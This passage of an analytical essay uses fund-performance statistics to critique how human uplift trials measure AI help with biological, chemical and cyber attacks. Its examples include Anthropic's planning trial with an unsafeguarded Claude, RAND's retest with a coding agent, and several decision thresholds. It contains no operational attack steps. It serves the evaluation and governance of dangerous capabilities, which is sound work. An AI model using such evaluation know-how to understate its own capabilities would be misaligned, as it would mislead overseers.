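Suppose a manager with no skill buys only shares in small companies, and an investor compares the fund with an index of large ones. If small companies do 2 points a year better on average, and the gap has a standard deviation of 8 points, the manager appears to have an information ratio of 0.25. A longer record makes the investor more confident in skill that doesn't exist, because the t-statistic rises from 0.8 after ten years to 1.6 after 43.

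The wrong control arm creates false uplift in the same way. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. The researchers call the improvement "revisionist uplift". But no group revised its plans with only a search engine, so the improvement also includes whatever people would have gained from a second day of work.

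Suppose the plans' average score rises from 40 to 50 on the second day, and would have risen to 46 without the model. The study would report an uplift of 10 points when the true figure is 4, and recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Adding a group that spent the second day revising with a search engine would solve this. The study's other main comparison avoids the problem because it compares people who had the model from the start with people who planned without it on their first day.

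### Skewed returns and fat tails

The formula for *t* works best when returns follow a bell curve. Many funds instead have negatively skewed returns, with frequent small gains and occasional large losses, or fat tails, meaning that extreme results are more common than a bell curve predicts. Bailey and López de Prado (2012), in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, worked out how much longer a record has to be to make up for this. López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, gives their minimum track record length as

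*n* = 1 + [1 − γ₃SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4) × SR²] × (*z* / (SR − SR\*))²,

where:

- *n* is the number of observations, such as months.
- SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per observation, and SR\* is the ratio it has to beat, often zero.
- γ₃ is the skewness, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains.
- γ₄ is the kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when the tails are fat.
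- *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence.

If monthly returns follow a bell curve, a manager with an annual ratio of 0.5 needs a record of 11.0 years. That rises to 12.3 years if the returns have a skewness of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78. The correction is proportionally larger for managers with high ratios. At an annual ratio of 2, it lengthens the required record by half, from 0.87 years to 1.31.

López de Prado also describes a fund with a high annual ratio of 1.59 over two years. If its returns followed a bell curve, the confidence that its true ratio was above zero would be 98%. Its returns were so skewed that the correct figure is 91%, and the fund would need a third year like the first two to pass 95%. An index of funds that bet on falling prices did so little better than cash that it would need a 122-year record to pass the same threshold.

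Skewness is less of a problem in a trial with two equal arms, because the arms tend to be similarly skewed and most of the skewness cancels when researchers subtract one average from the other. It can matter when researchers compare a single group with a fixed number, as Anthropic did with its threshold of 1.8 critical failures. One terrible plan among ten can then change the average a lot.

### Calm records

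No formula can correct a record for a disaster that hasn't happened yet. A fund that sells insurance against market crashes earns a steady income until one happens. If the chance of a crash is 5% a year, the fund has a 60% chance of ten calm years. Its record would then show high returns, little variation and perhaps no skewness at all, so the manager would look skilled even under the corrected formula.

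*Dynamic Investment Opportunities and Cross-Section of Hedge Fund Returns* (Agarwal, Bakshi and Huij, 2008) found that hedge funds carry substantial risks related to volatility, skewness and fat tails, while mutual funds differ little from one another in their exposure to these risks. Some of the hedge fund returns that look like skill may therefore be payment for taking those risks.

Years without an AI-assisted catastrophe are similarly weak evidence of safety. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack in any year is 1% without chatbots and 3% with them. The chance of four years without an attack is 96% if chatbots make no difference and 89% if they triple the risk. Someone who first thought both possibilities equally likely should lower the probability that chatbots triple the risk only from 50% to 48%.

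Trials can also miss rare but important effects. If AI gives enormous help to one person in a hundred and none to the rest, there is a 46% chance that an arm of 77 people includes nobody it helps. As with the insurance fund, many small samples would understate the effect. The average across many repeated trials would still be right, but researchers usually run only one.

### Observations that repeat each other

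A record may also contain less information than its length suggests. If good months tend to follow good months, a manager's annual returns vary more than they would if the months were independent. Analysts often convert a monthly Sharpe ratio to an annual one by multiplying it by √12, which is correct only in special cases. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) found that correlation between months could cause a hedge fund's annual ratio to be overstated by as much as 65%.

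At that extreme, a reported Sharpe ratio of 1 would mean a true ratio of 0.61, and the record needed for 95% confidence would rise from 2.7 years to 7.4. One cause of this overstatement is that some funds hold assets that rarely trade, so their reported values change more smoothly than their true values. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov studied 908 hedge funds and developed a Sharpe ratio that adjusts for this smoothing.

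In an uplift trial, the same problem arises when each person does several tasks. If *n* people each do *k* tasks, and the correlation between any two of a person's results is ρ, the effective sample size is

*nk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

The 77 people with AI in the Active Site trial had five tasks each, for a total of 385 results. With a correlation of 0.5 between tasks, these are equivalent to 385/3, or about 128, independent results. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and success at virus production. If that applied to every pair of tasks, the 385 results would be equivalent to about 148 independent ones.

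The benefit of adding tasks shrinks quickly. With a correlation of 0.5 between tasks, a second task raises the effective sample from 77 to 103, but going from five tasks to 20 raises it only from 128 to 147. No number of tasks could raise it above 77/0.5 = 154. Recruiting another 77 people would double the effective sample.

*Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a study of people defending a simulated computer network against an AI attacker, counts its sample size correctly. The study used two versions of a game, with 40 people playing 40 rounds of each. That makes 1,600 choices per version, but the researchers treat the participant as the unit of analysis and report a sample size of 40.

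Variation in AI's benefit from person to person limits the precision of a crossover study. The ten people who alternated between conditions in Zhang's study produced roughly 400 answers. But if AI's benefit has a standard deviation of 10 points between people, the standard error of the average benefit can't fall below 10/√10, or 3.2 points, however many questions they answer.

Measuring the same people more often adds even less. In López de Prado's figures, using daily instead of monthly returns gives an investor about 20 times as many observations, but the record needed at a ratio of 0.5 falls only from 11.0 years to 10.8. This is because the average return over a decade depends on where the fund started and finished, not on the daily prices in between. Similarly, the best guesses that Zhang's participants submitted every half hour are useful for studying how quickly people improve, but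 they don't count as extra participants.

Fund managers who make more independent bets each year can be judged on a shorter record. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* cites a rule from Grinold (1989) that the expected information ratio equals the manager's skill, measured as the correlation between forecasts and results, times the square root of the number of independent bets each year. With a skill of 0.05, a hundred bets give a ratio of 0.5. Four hundred bets give a ratio of 1, which cuts the necessary record from 11 years to under three. But a hundred purchases of oil company shares may amount to only a few independent bets, because the shares rise and fall together.

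### The best of many

Suppose 100 managers with no skill each have a ten-year record. The best of them will have an information ratio of about 0.8 on average, though each manager has less than a 1% chance of doing that well. An investor who sees only the best record will probably mistake luck for skill. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this using the number of strategies the researcher tried, so their correction works only if the researcher discloses that number.

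*Backtesting* says the right reduction to a reported ratio depends on how strong the result was, and calls the common rule of thumb of cutting the ratio in half a serious mistake. With a simple Bonferroni correction for ten tests, a *t* of 4 falls by 15%, to 3.4, which is still convincing, while a *t* of 2.5 falls by 38%, to 1.5, which isn't.

Suppose a developer tests a model on eight tasks, with 40 new people in each arm of each trial, and the model has no effect. The largest measured uplift will average about 0.3 standard deviations. Investment firms nearly always want to advertise their best result, but an AI developer may prefer to report its lowest. If the model truly raises performance by 0.3 standard deviations on all eight tasks, the smallest measured uplift will average about zero. A developer that reported only that task would make the model appear to give no help. The same problem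 arises if the developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only one trial.

Honest researchers can also get a misleading positive result if they make many comparisons. Gupta and colleagues list nine measures of a plan's quality, such as its accuracy and its chance of evading the police. Applying all nine to four kinds of weapon and two kinds of uplift gives 72 comparisons, before counting the separate stages of each plan. If the model had no effect, between three and four of these would still be significant at the 5% level on average. The researchers separate preliminary screening signals from confirmed findings, and confirmed an important uplift only for radiological plans. The best check on a result like that is to repeat the experiment with new participants.

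Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing four secondary outcomes, because each task reflected a distinct laboratory skill. Skipping the adjustment is fair when asking whether AI helps with one specific task, such as cell culture, but not when searching the tasks for the one where AI helps most.

Readers can't correct for trials they never hear about. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes run a secure registry where researchers record their plans before collecting data, with restricted access because the plans may contain dangerous details. If developers had to register every uplift trial, regulators could see whether a developer ran only one trial or ran eight and published the most convenient result.

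### Why trials are faster, and what they still miss

Trials have two large advantages over investment records. First, random assignment gives researchers a control arm that works during the same weeks and under the same conditions, whereas investors have to choose a benchmark and hope it carries the same risks as the fund. Second, many people can take part at the same time. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations requires about 50 people in each arm, so a trial can take a few weeks, whereas detecting the skill of a fund manager with an information ratio of 0.5 would take 25 years.

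More participants do not lengthen the evaluation horizon, however. A thousand one-hour sessions can measure the uplift on a one-hour task precisely, but no participant will discover that a mistake in the first month has ruined the third month's work, or give up after a fourth failure. *Bounded Reasoning* acknowledges the same limit in its own design. Its results apply to a horizon of 40 rounds, and the researchers say the study can't replace following a working security team over time.

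Researchers with a fixed budget have to trade the number of people against the length of the task. Suppose they can pay for 6,000 participant-hours, about a quarter of what the Active Site trial offered its participants. Suppose also that they choose each task so that 20% of people succeed without AI. The last column uses a one-sided 5% test and the sample-size formula for two success rates:

| Length of task | People per arm | Smallest uplift with 90% power |
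|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,000 | 3 points |
| 8 hours | 375 | 9 points |
| 40 hours | 75 | 21 points |
| 150 hours | 20 | 41 points |
| 1,000 hours (about six months' work) | 3 | None |

With three people per arm, the result can be significant only if everyone with AI succeeds and everyone without it fails. Even if AI made success certain, all three people without it would fail only about half the time.

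The one-hour trial is the most precise, but it may be a poor guide to a six-month project. Suppose the uplift on a one-hour task typically differs from the uplift on the six-month project by 20 points, and that this gap shrinks to 15 points for an 8-hour task, 10 for a 40-hour task and 5 for a 150-hour task. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the gap. Researchers can combine it with the error from chance by adding the squares of the two and taking the square root. If AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, the results are:

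| Length of task | Error from chance | Error from the shorter horizon | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 point | 20 points | 20 points |
| 8 hours | 3 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| 40 hours | 7 points | 10 points | 12 points |
| 150 hours | 14 points | 5 points | 15 points |
| 1,000 hours | 37 points | 0 points | 37 points |

The 40-hour trial is the best choice here, although it is neither the most precise nor the most realistic. With four times the budget, about as much as the Active Site trial had, the 150-hour trial would be better, because its combined error would be 9 points, compared with 11 for the 40-hour trial. Beyond some point, spending extra money on a longer task reduces the combined error more than spending it on more people, as long as the developer doesn't replace the model before the trial ends.

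That point depends on how quickly the error from a short horizon shrinks. Researchers could start to measure that rate by randomly assigning people to shorter and longer versions of the same project, with and without AI, and comparing the uplift at each length. The experiment would need many participants because it measures the difference between two uplifts, but it would replace the most important invented numbers in this calculation with measured ones.

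## How long a result holds when models change

Developers usually replace the model before a long trial ends. According to Righetti's article for METR, four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. A team of four had worked on the trial for more than a year. The novices' eight weeks in the laboratory ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

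The results of RAND's cyber trial became outdated even faster. Aguirre and colleagues finished testing people in January 2026 and published in late May, but AI agents available in April could already solve the challenges that almost no one in the trial had solved.

Researchers can run a new model through a benchmark without recruiting anyone, but a trial needs new participants each time. One practitioner Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained about reviewers who ask why a study didn't try some other model, as if the study were a benchmark "that you can just re-run".

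A finding that AI gave little help goes out of date quickly, because the next model may give more. A finding that AI helped a lot lasts longer, because newer models are rarely less capable, although their safeguards may be stricter. The control arm's success rate probably stays valid longer than either finding, because people and websites change less in a year than AI models do.

### A trial every six months

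Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release, which is too short for a long trial of every model. Righetti proposes that developers keep running benchmarks on each model, while a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first, checks whether the benchmarks still indicate what people can do with AI. When models scored below experts, benchmarks alone could help rule out danger, but models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks.

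The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range that Righetti gives for leading biology benchmarks, from an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test to $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can reuse a benchmark, but they can no longer use it to rule out danger once models beat the experts, which often happens within months. Righetti also says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are there. That is true if participants can switch between models, as they could in the Active Site trial, but measuring each model's uplift separately would take a separate group for each model.

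Two trials a year would be too few to convert benchmark scores into uplift. Suppose a model that scores 40% on a benchmark gives novices 4 points of uplift in one trial, and a model that scores 60% gives 8 points in the next. A straight line through these results predicts 12 points for a model that scores 80%. That prediction would be unreliable, because a line fits any two results perfectly and each trial's margin of error could easily be larger than the 4-point difference between them. The trials would be more useful for showing that a benchmark is misleading, as the Active Site trial did.

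Results for some models would also come late. If a trial starts every six months and takes three months to produce results, a model released just after one starts will have been in use for almost nine months before the next trial's results are available. Active Site took about eight months from the first session to publication. At that pace, the longest delay would be about 14 months.

Righetti therefore limits the proposal to releases that developers can meaningfully reverse. If a model runs on the developer's own computers and a later trial shows that it is more dangerous than expected, the developer can tighten its safeguards, though it can't take back answers that people have already saved. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The proposal doesn't suit downloadable models, which nobody can recall, or cases where the stakes are too high or the next trial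 is too far away.

Safeguards also take time to build. Righetti thinks the filters that recently blocked dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months. A developer that starts building them only after an alarming trial result adds those months to the wait, so he recommends building and testing safeguards beforehand. He also wants researchers to start piloting trials with expert teams now, because these teams are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

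### Testing newer models on an old trial

RAND found a quick way to update its cyber trial. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Their simple prompts contained no real cyber knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck. The agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, and the full set cost less than $20.

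This is strong evidence that the old result no longer describes what a novice can do with AI, even though no novices took part. The main uncertainty is how many novices could install the agent, start it and notice when it is stuck. If 60% could do that and the agent then nearly always succeeded, about 60% would finish a challenge that almost nobody finished before. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that installation may daunt some people, but point out that a chatbot can help.

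The retest can't show how much of the improvement came from better models, because the researchers also replaced chatbots with an agent that does the work itself. In at least one case, a model used progress that a different model had left on the target system. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a sign of how agents might exploit systems that somebody has already broken into. It also means the later model's success is not independent evidence that it could have done the whole task. Restoring the target to its original state before every attempt would prevent this carryover.

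An agent can't redo the laboratory trial in the same way, but researchers can check the advice participants received. Rodriguez and colleagues, from the nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, reconstructed what participants did and when, and read their conversations with the models. They started with a part of the cloning task that people do at a computer, choosing materials and a method, partly because they expected AI to be good at it and partly because participants' notebooks showed whether the choices were right.

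Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, 29 made choices that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that led to the failures.

Their counts allow a rough estimate of what better advice might have achieved. If all 60 people had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate as the 29, about 25 would have succeeded. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. The risk ratio for cloning would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85.

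If a third of the extra successes had also completed the other two core tasks, as a third of the original 12 did, about eight people in the AI group would have finished the whole sequence instead of four. That is 11%, compared with 6.6% for the internet group, and a trial of the same size would probably still fail to detect the difference.

These figures could be too high, because the 29 who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work. They could be too low if newer models also help with the hands-on steps or lead some of the other 17 people to start. Transcripts can't show whether the figures are too high or too low, because a participant who got a better answer would have asked a different next question, and might have ignored the advice anyway. Checking advice can show that an obstacle has gone, but measuring how many people get stuck at the next one requires new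 participants.

### New models, one control arm

If decision-makers need ongoing evidence for a while, Righetti suggests a "continuous" trial, which keeps recruiting new participants as developers release new models. Medical researchers use a similar design, called a platform trial, in which they add and drop treatments over time and compare them all with one shared control arm.

Testing three models in separate trials with 75 people per arm takes 450 people, while testing them together against one shared control arm takes 300. But luck in the control arm then affects every comparison. If the controls happen to do 5 points worse than they normally would, all three models will look 5 points better than they are. A larger control arm reduces this problem. For a fixed total number of people, comparisons are most precise when the control arm is about √3, or 1.7, times as large as each model's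 arm, provided that results vary about equally in every arm.

Comparing a new model with controls who took part before it came out can be misleading, although it would save even more. In June 2020, RECOVERY, a British platform trial of COVID-19 treatments, found that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among hospital patients who needed oxygen, and doctors soon began giving it routinely. If researchers had then compared patients on a new drug with controls from that spring, they would have credited the new drug with lives that the steroid saved.

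The same can happen in an uplift trial. Suppose the true success rates change like this over a year:

| | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% | 16% |
| Model A | 30% | 33% |
| Model B | Not yet released | 36% |

The control arm improves because useful pages are easier to find, and model A's users improve because people have become better at using AI. Model A has not changed, but its uplift has fallen from 20 points to 17.

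Compared with controls from the same months, model B's uplift is 36% − 16%, or 20 points. Compared with the earlier controls, it appears to be 26 points. Mixing equal numbers of old and new controls gives an average of 13% and an uplift of 23 points. In general, the error is

share of controls who are old × (control rate now − control rate then),

which here is 0.5 × 6 points, or 3 points.

Participants' growing skill with AI distorts comparisons between models tested at different times. Model B is 3 points better than model A when both are tested in the same months, but it looks 6 points better when compared with model A's participants from the first half of the year. Half of the apparent improvement therefore comes from participants' greater skill.

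The control arm could also get worse over time, so researchers can't assume they know the direction of the error from reusing old controls. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of working with AI, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The trials don't show whether months of using AI have a lasting effect, or whether the result applies to laboratory work. But if habitual users became less persistent and the internet-only rate fell from 10% to 7%, reusing the old controls would make model B's uplift look 3 points too small.

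Reusing old controls also does little to reduce the total error. With 75 people using model B and 75 current controls, the standard error of the uplift is 7.0 points. Adding 75 old controls reduces it to 6.2 points but introduces the 3-point error, for a combined error of 6.9 points. Even an unlimited number of perfect controls would only reduce the standard error to 5.5 points, because the chance variation in model B's group would remain.

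Medical researchers usually base the main analysis on controls who joined while the new treatment was available and who could have received it. An uplift trial can do the same by assigning some people to the control arm in every period. A separate analysis can add controls from earlier periods to show how much including them changes the result.

Testing first for a change in the control arm does not make it safe to reuse old controls. With 75 old controls and 75 new ones, a standard two-sided test has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 16%. Researchers who pool the groups whenever the test finds no significant difference will therefore usually pool them despite the rise.

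Another remedy is to estimate the change over time and correct for it. Model A was in the trial throughout, and its users' success rate rose by 3 points. If researchers assume that every arm changed equally, they will adjust the old controls' success rate from 10% to 13%, when the right figure is 16%. That assumption can be reasonable in medicine, for example if all the patients become healthier, but it is doubtful for AI. Practice with chatbots mainly helps people who have a chatbot, while better websites matter most to people who have nothing else.

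Keeping model A in the trial is still worthwhile because it shows how much users have improved with an unchanged model. But the developer may alter or withdraw it. As Paskov and colleagues describe, developers could guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study, through restricted access if necessary. A downloadable model is an easy alternative, since researchers can keep a copy.

If a model update reaches all participants using the model at once, the comparison with the control arm is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some participants get the update before others, people in the same arm are using different versions of the model.

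Old controls are safest to reuse when the effect is very large. If almost nobody without AI finished RAND's harder challenges in 2025, a rise to 5% a year later would hardly change the comparison with an agent that solves all of them. The effects in the laboratory trial were modest, so a change of that size could be as large as the uplift.

### When people won't work without AI

A continuous trial needs a steady supply of people willing to work without AI, and METR's studies of programmers suggest that such people are getting harder to find. The second study covered 57 experienced developers and more than 800 tasks from their own projects. Some people declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and some participants held back tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared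 working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

METR estimated that AI made the 47 newly recruited developers 4% faster, with a confidence interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. It estimated an 18% speed-up for the ten returning developers, compared with a 19% slowdown in the first study. That difference is not reliable evidence that AI improved dramatically in less than a year, because only some of the original group returned, the pay was lower, and the developers had become more selective about their tasks.

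If people hold back from a study the tasks where AI helps most, measured uplift can fall while real uplift rises. Suppose all of a group of developers' tasks take equally long without AI. In the first year, AI saves half the time on 40% of the tasks and a tenth on the rest, an average saving of 26%. If the developers hold back half of the tasks where AI helps most, researchers will measure a saving of 20%. In the second year, a better model saves 70% of the time on 60% of the tasks and a tenth on the rest, so the true average rises to 46%. If the developers now hold back all of the tasks where AI helps most, the measured saving falls to 10%.

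Even the time records became unreliable, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed between tasks with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. In a May survey, METR (2026) tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value, meaning value to respondents, their teams or their managers. The distinction is useful, but METR's earlier work found that people's estimates of how much AI helps them can be quite unreliable.

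Researchers set the tasks in biology and cyber trials, so participants can't withhold any. But if the most enthusiastic AI users don't sign up, the result applies only to people who are willing to work without AI.

METR suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and a return to tasks that the researchers set. In its November 2026 pilot, everyone had either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. That should make recruitment easier, because nobody has to work without AI. Everyone also did the same task, so nobody could hold one back. People with Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6, but that doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

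In principle, researchers could multiply the results of successive trials to estimate the total effect, which would also help them notice when small increases add up to a large one. Suppose each of four new models makes people 1.5 times as fast as the one before, and each trial's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 2.05. The total speed-up since the original model is 1.5⁴, or about 5, but its interval runs from 2.7 to 9.5. The calculation also assumes that every trial used a similar task and similar people. If users have grown more skilled and get more out of the newest models than the original participants would have, the product will include the effect of that skill as well as the improvement in the models.

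Including a small group without AI every year or two would directly check the total. Long projects most need this check, but it would be harder to run for them because recruiting people for eight weeks in a laboratory is harder than recruiting them for a fixed task that takes a day or two.

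## From a measured difference to a decision about safeguards

Suppose a careful trial finds that AI triples novices' success rate. Whether the developer should do anything about it depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed, and how much damage each success would do. Risk analysts multiply the three:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

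Suppose 100 novices a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI and a 0.3% chance with it. Expected successes rise from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, and expected deaths from 1,000 to 3,000. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year rises from about 10% to 26%.

The same arithmetic for other attackers shows that the largest risk ratio doesn't always do the most harm. All these numbers are invented:

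| Attackers | Attempts a year | Success without AI and with it | Risk ratio | Deaths per success | Extra expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novices | 100 | 0.1% and 0.3% | 3.0 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Trained individuals | 2 | 5% and 10% | 2.0 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Funded expert teams | 0.1 | 20% and 30% | 1.5 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The expert teams get the smallest proportional benefit and make only one attempt per decade, but they account for most of the extra deaths because their weapon is much deadlier.

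AI can also change the number of attempts, which a trial can't measure because the researchers decide how many people take part. If a chatbot made an attack look feasible to people who would otherwise never have tried, and novice attempts rose from 100 to 150, expected deaths would be 4,500 instead of 3,000. There is little data on attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so some people do try. But a count of blocked users would include some who would have gone no further and leave out everyone who used another tool.

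### Measuring a part and modelling the rest

A trial can't directly measure a change in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. If 150 people took part, half of them using AI, there would be a 74% chance that nobody succeeded. Detecting the difference with 90% power would take about 8,500 people per arm. No responsible researcher would let participants attempt the whole attack, either.

Researchers therefore have to measure an intermediate ability and estimate the rest. Suppose 10% of novices can do the laboratory work without AI and 30% can with it, as in the running example, and 1% of those who can do it would also complete the other steps. The overall chances of success are then 0.1% without AI and 0.3% with it. A trial of the laboratory work needs only about 65 people per arm.

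The 1% is a guess, and the estimate of harm is no more reliable than that guess. If the true figure is 0.1%, expected deaths fall tenfold, though the ratio is still 3. If AI also helps with the later stages and raises the 1% to 2%, the ratio becomes 6.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a model of this kind for lone attackers who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. It combines the number of people with different levels of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that the authorities stop them, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. In a scenario where AI lets an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan, the estimated yearly chance of such an epidemic rises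 from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000.

Part of that sevenfold increase comes from assuming that people without a biology doctorate would become twice as likely to try. Righetti's 90% interval for expected deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave a median of 8,000, with a similarly wide range. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for its central estimate, but developers still have to decide how much uplift is too much, even if they refuse to make such an estimate.

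### Anthropic's 2025 planning trial

In May 2025, Anthropic used a human trial to help decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards. Groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through two contractors, had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

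| | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would mean acceptable risk, and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic concluded that it was too close to rule out the need for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests and better security against theft of the model.

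That was a sensible reading of a small trial. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.7. The trial could not show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8.

The ratio compares marks, not success rates. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so both groups would have scored zero if only workable plans counted. A plan that earns 2.5 times as many marks might be 2.5 times as likely to work, or ten times as likely, or it might still have no chance of working.

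### Where the multipliers came from

The two multipliers appeared earlier in 2025, in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had preregistered a different test, in which an average score of 80% among people with the model would indicate dangerous capabilities. It then added the multipliers, 2.8 and 5, which it said came from "further threat analysis" of what would matter in a "real-world" uplift trial. The card doesn't show the calculation, and Anthropic keeps some of its thresholds private because it considers them sensitive.

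Anthropic applied similar limits to the written exercise and called this conservative, because writing a plan leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. If AI helps less with those, models will reach the limit early. But the exercise can also err in the opposite direction. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4, and no model could have reached 5. (The 80% score corresponds to a ratio of 3.2.) AI's help can also multiply over the many steps of a real attack, so the exercise may understate it.

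Changing the marking scheme also moved the result by more than Opus 4's distance from the threshold. People using Sonnet 3.7 originally scored about 2.1 times as high as those without it. Under Deloitte's updated scheme, the ratio was 1.53, which is 27% lower. Opus 4 was only 10% below the threshold of 2.8.

A multiplier can serve as a safety limit only if somebody has decided how much extra harm is tolerable, since

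largest acceptable ratio = 1 + (tolerable extra harm ÷ harm without AI).

With Righetti's baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year, a 2.8-fold increase in the overall risk would mean 3,600 more deaths a year, and a fivefold increase would mean 8,000 more. Anthropic may have used a much lower baseline, and the same multipliers would then imply far fewer additional deaths. Without knowing Anthropic's baseline, outsiders can't tell whether a limit of 2.8 is strict or lax.

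Anthropic doubted that anyone could do this calculation well. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published the same month as the Opus 4 results, says confident quantitative statements about the risk or the expected damage were "not currently feasible". That is hard to reconcile with a limit stated to one decimal place. In February 2026, Anthropic stated the limit more simply, listing 2.8 as the ASL-3 threshold for this trial, though it also said that strong test results were hard to translate into how much a model would help a real attacker over several months.

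### From novices to expert teams

Anthropic has required ASL-3 protections for every model about as capable as Opus 4 or better, and it uses automated tests to compare models. It no longer relies on new trials to decide whether its strongest models help novices. By February 2026, it was reserving the more expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where a low result could justify lighter safeguards.

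As a precaution, Anthropic treats several of its 2026 models, including Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5, as having reached CB-1, the threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic added that it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold". These are decisions to act as if the models help novices, which is a weaker claim than having measured that they do. By contrast, Anthropic considered Sonnet 5, a less capable model released in June 2026, to give limited uplift to people who lack the ability to make such weapons.

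The open question is now CB-2, which concerns whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 because the model had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. No expert who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its help as equal to a world-leading specialist's.

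By contrast, one exercise suggests that Mythos 5.1 makes up for much of a generalist's missing expertise. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Anthropic reports that the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and that the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. But every team had the model, so we can't tell how much of the similarity was due to it. Five teams are also too few to establish that the groups were equally good, and planning a defence may need different expertise from planning a weapon.

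The wording of CB-2 affects the answer too. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The threshold now refers to replacing world-leading specialists, a change Anthropic calls a clarification. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He might be right, because by the invented figures in the table above, a model that raised an expert team's chance of success from 20% to 30% by saving time and catching errors would add 10,000 expected deaths a year without replacing any specialist.

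The outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 but criticised the company's reliance on a few experts. The three chemists' ratings differed so much that replacing one chemist could have changed the overall results considerably. The reviewers also suspected that an automated test of biological design had understated the model's ability. They estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources Anthropic gave the model.

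They wanted more experts, new automated tests and a check by someone outside the company. But SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that companies often decide what outside testers may examine, and that no company has to act on what the testers find.

### Two decision rules

A developer with an uncertain result can follow one of two rules. Under a proof rule, it adds safeguards once a trial shows that the model gives uplift. Under an exclusion rule, it adds safeguards unless a trial has ruled out a large uplift, which requires an equivalence test. Suppose "large" means at least a doubling of the success rate:

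| 95% interval for the risk ratio | Proof rule | Exclusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 to 2.62 (the Active Site trial) | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 0.8 to 1.3 (invented) | No safeguards | No safeguards |
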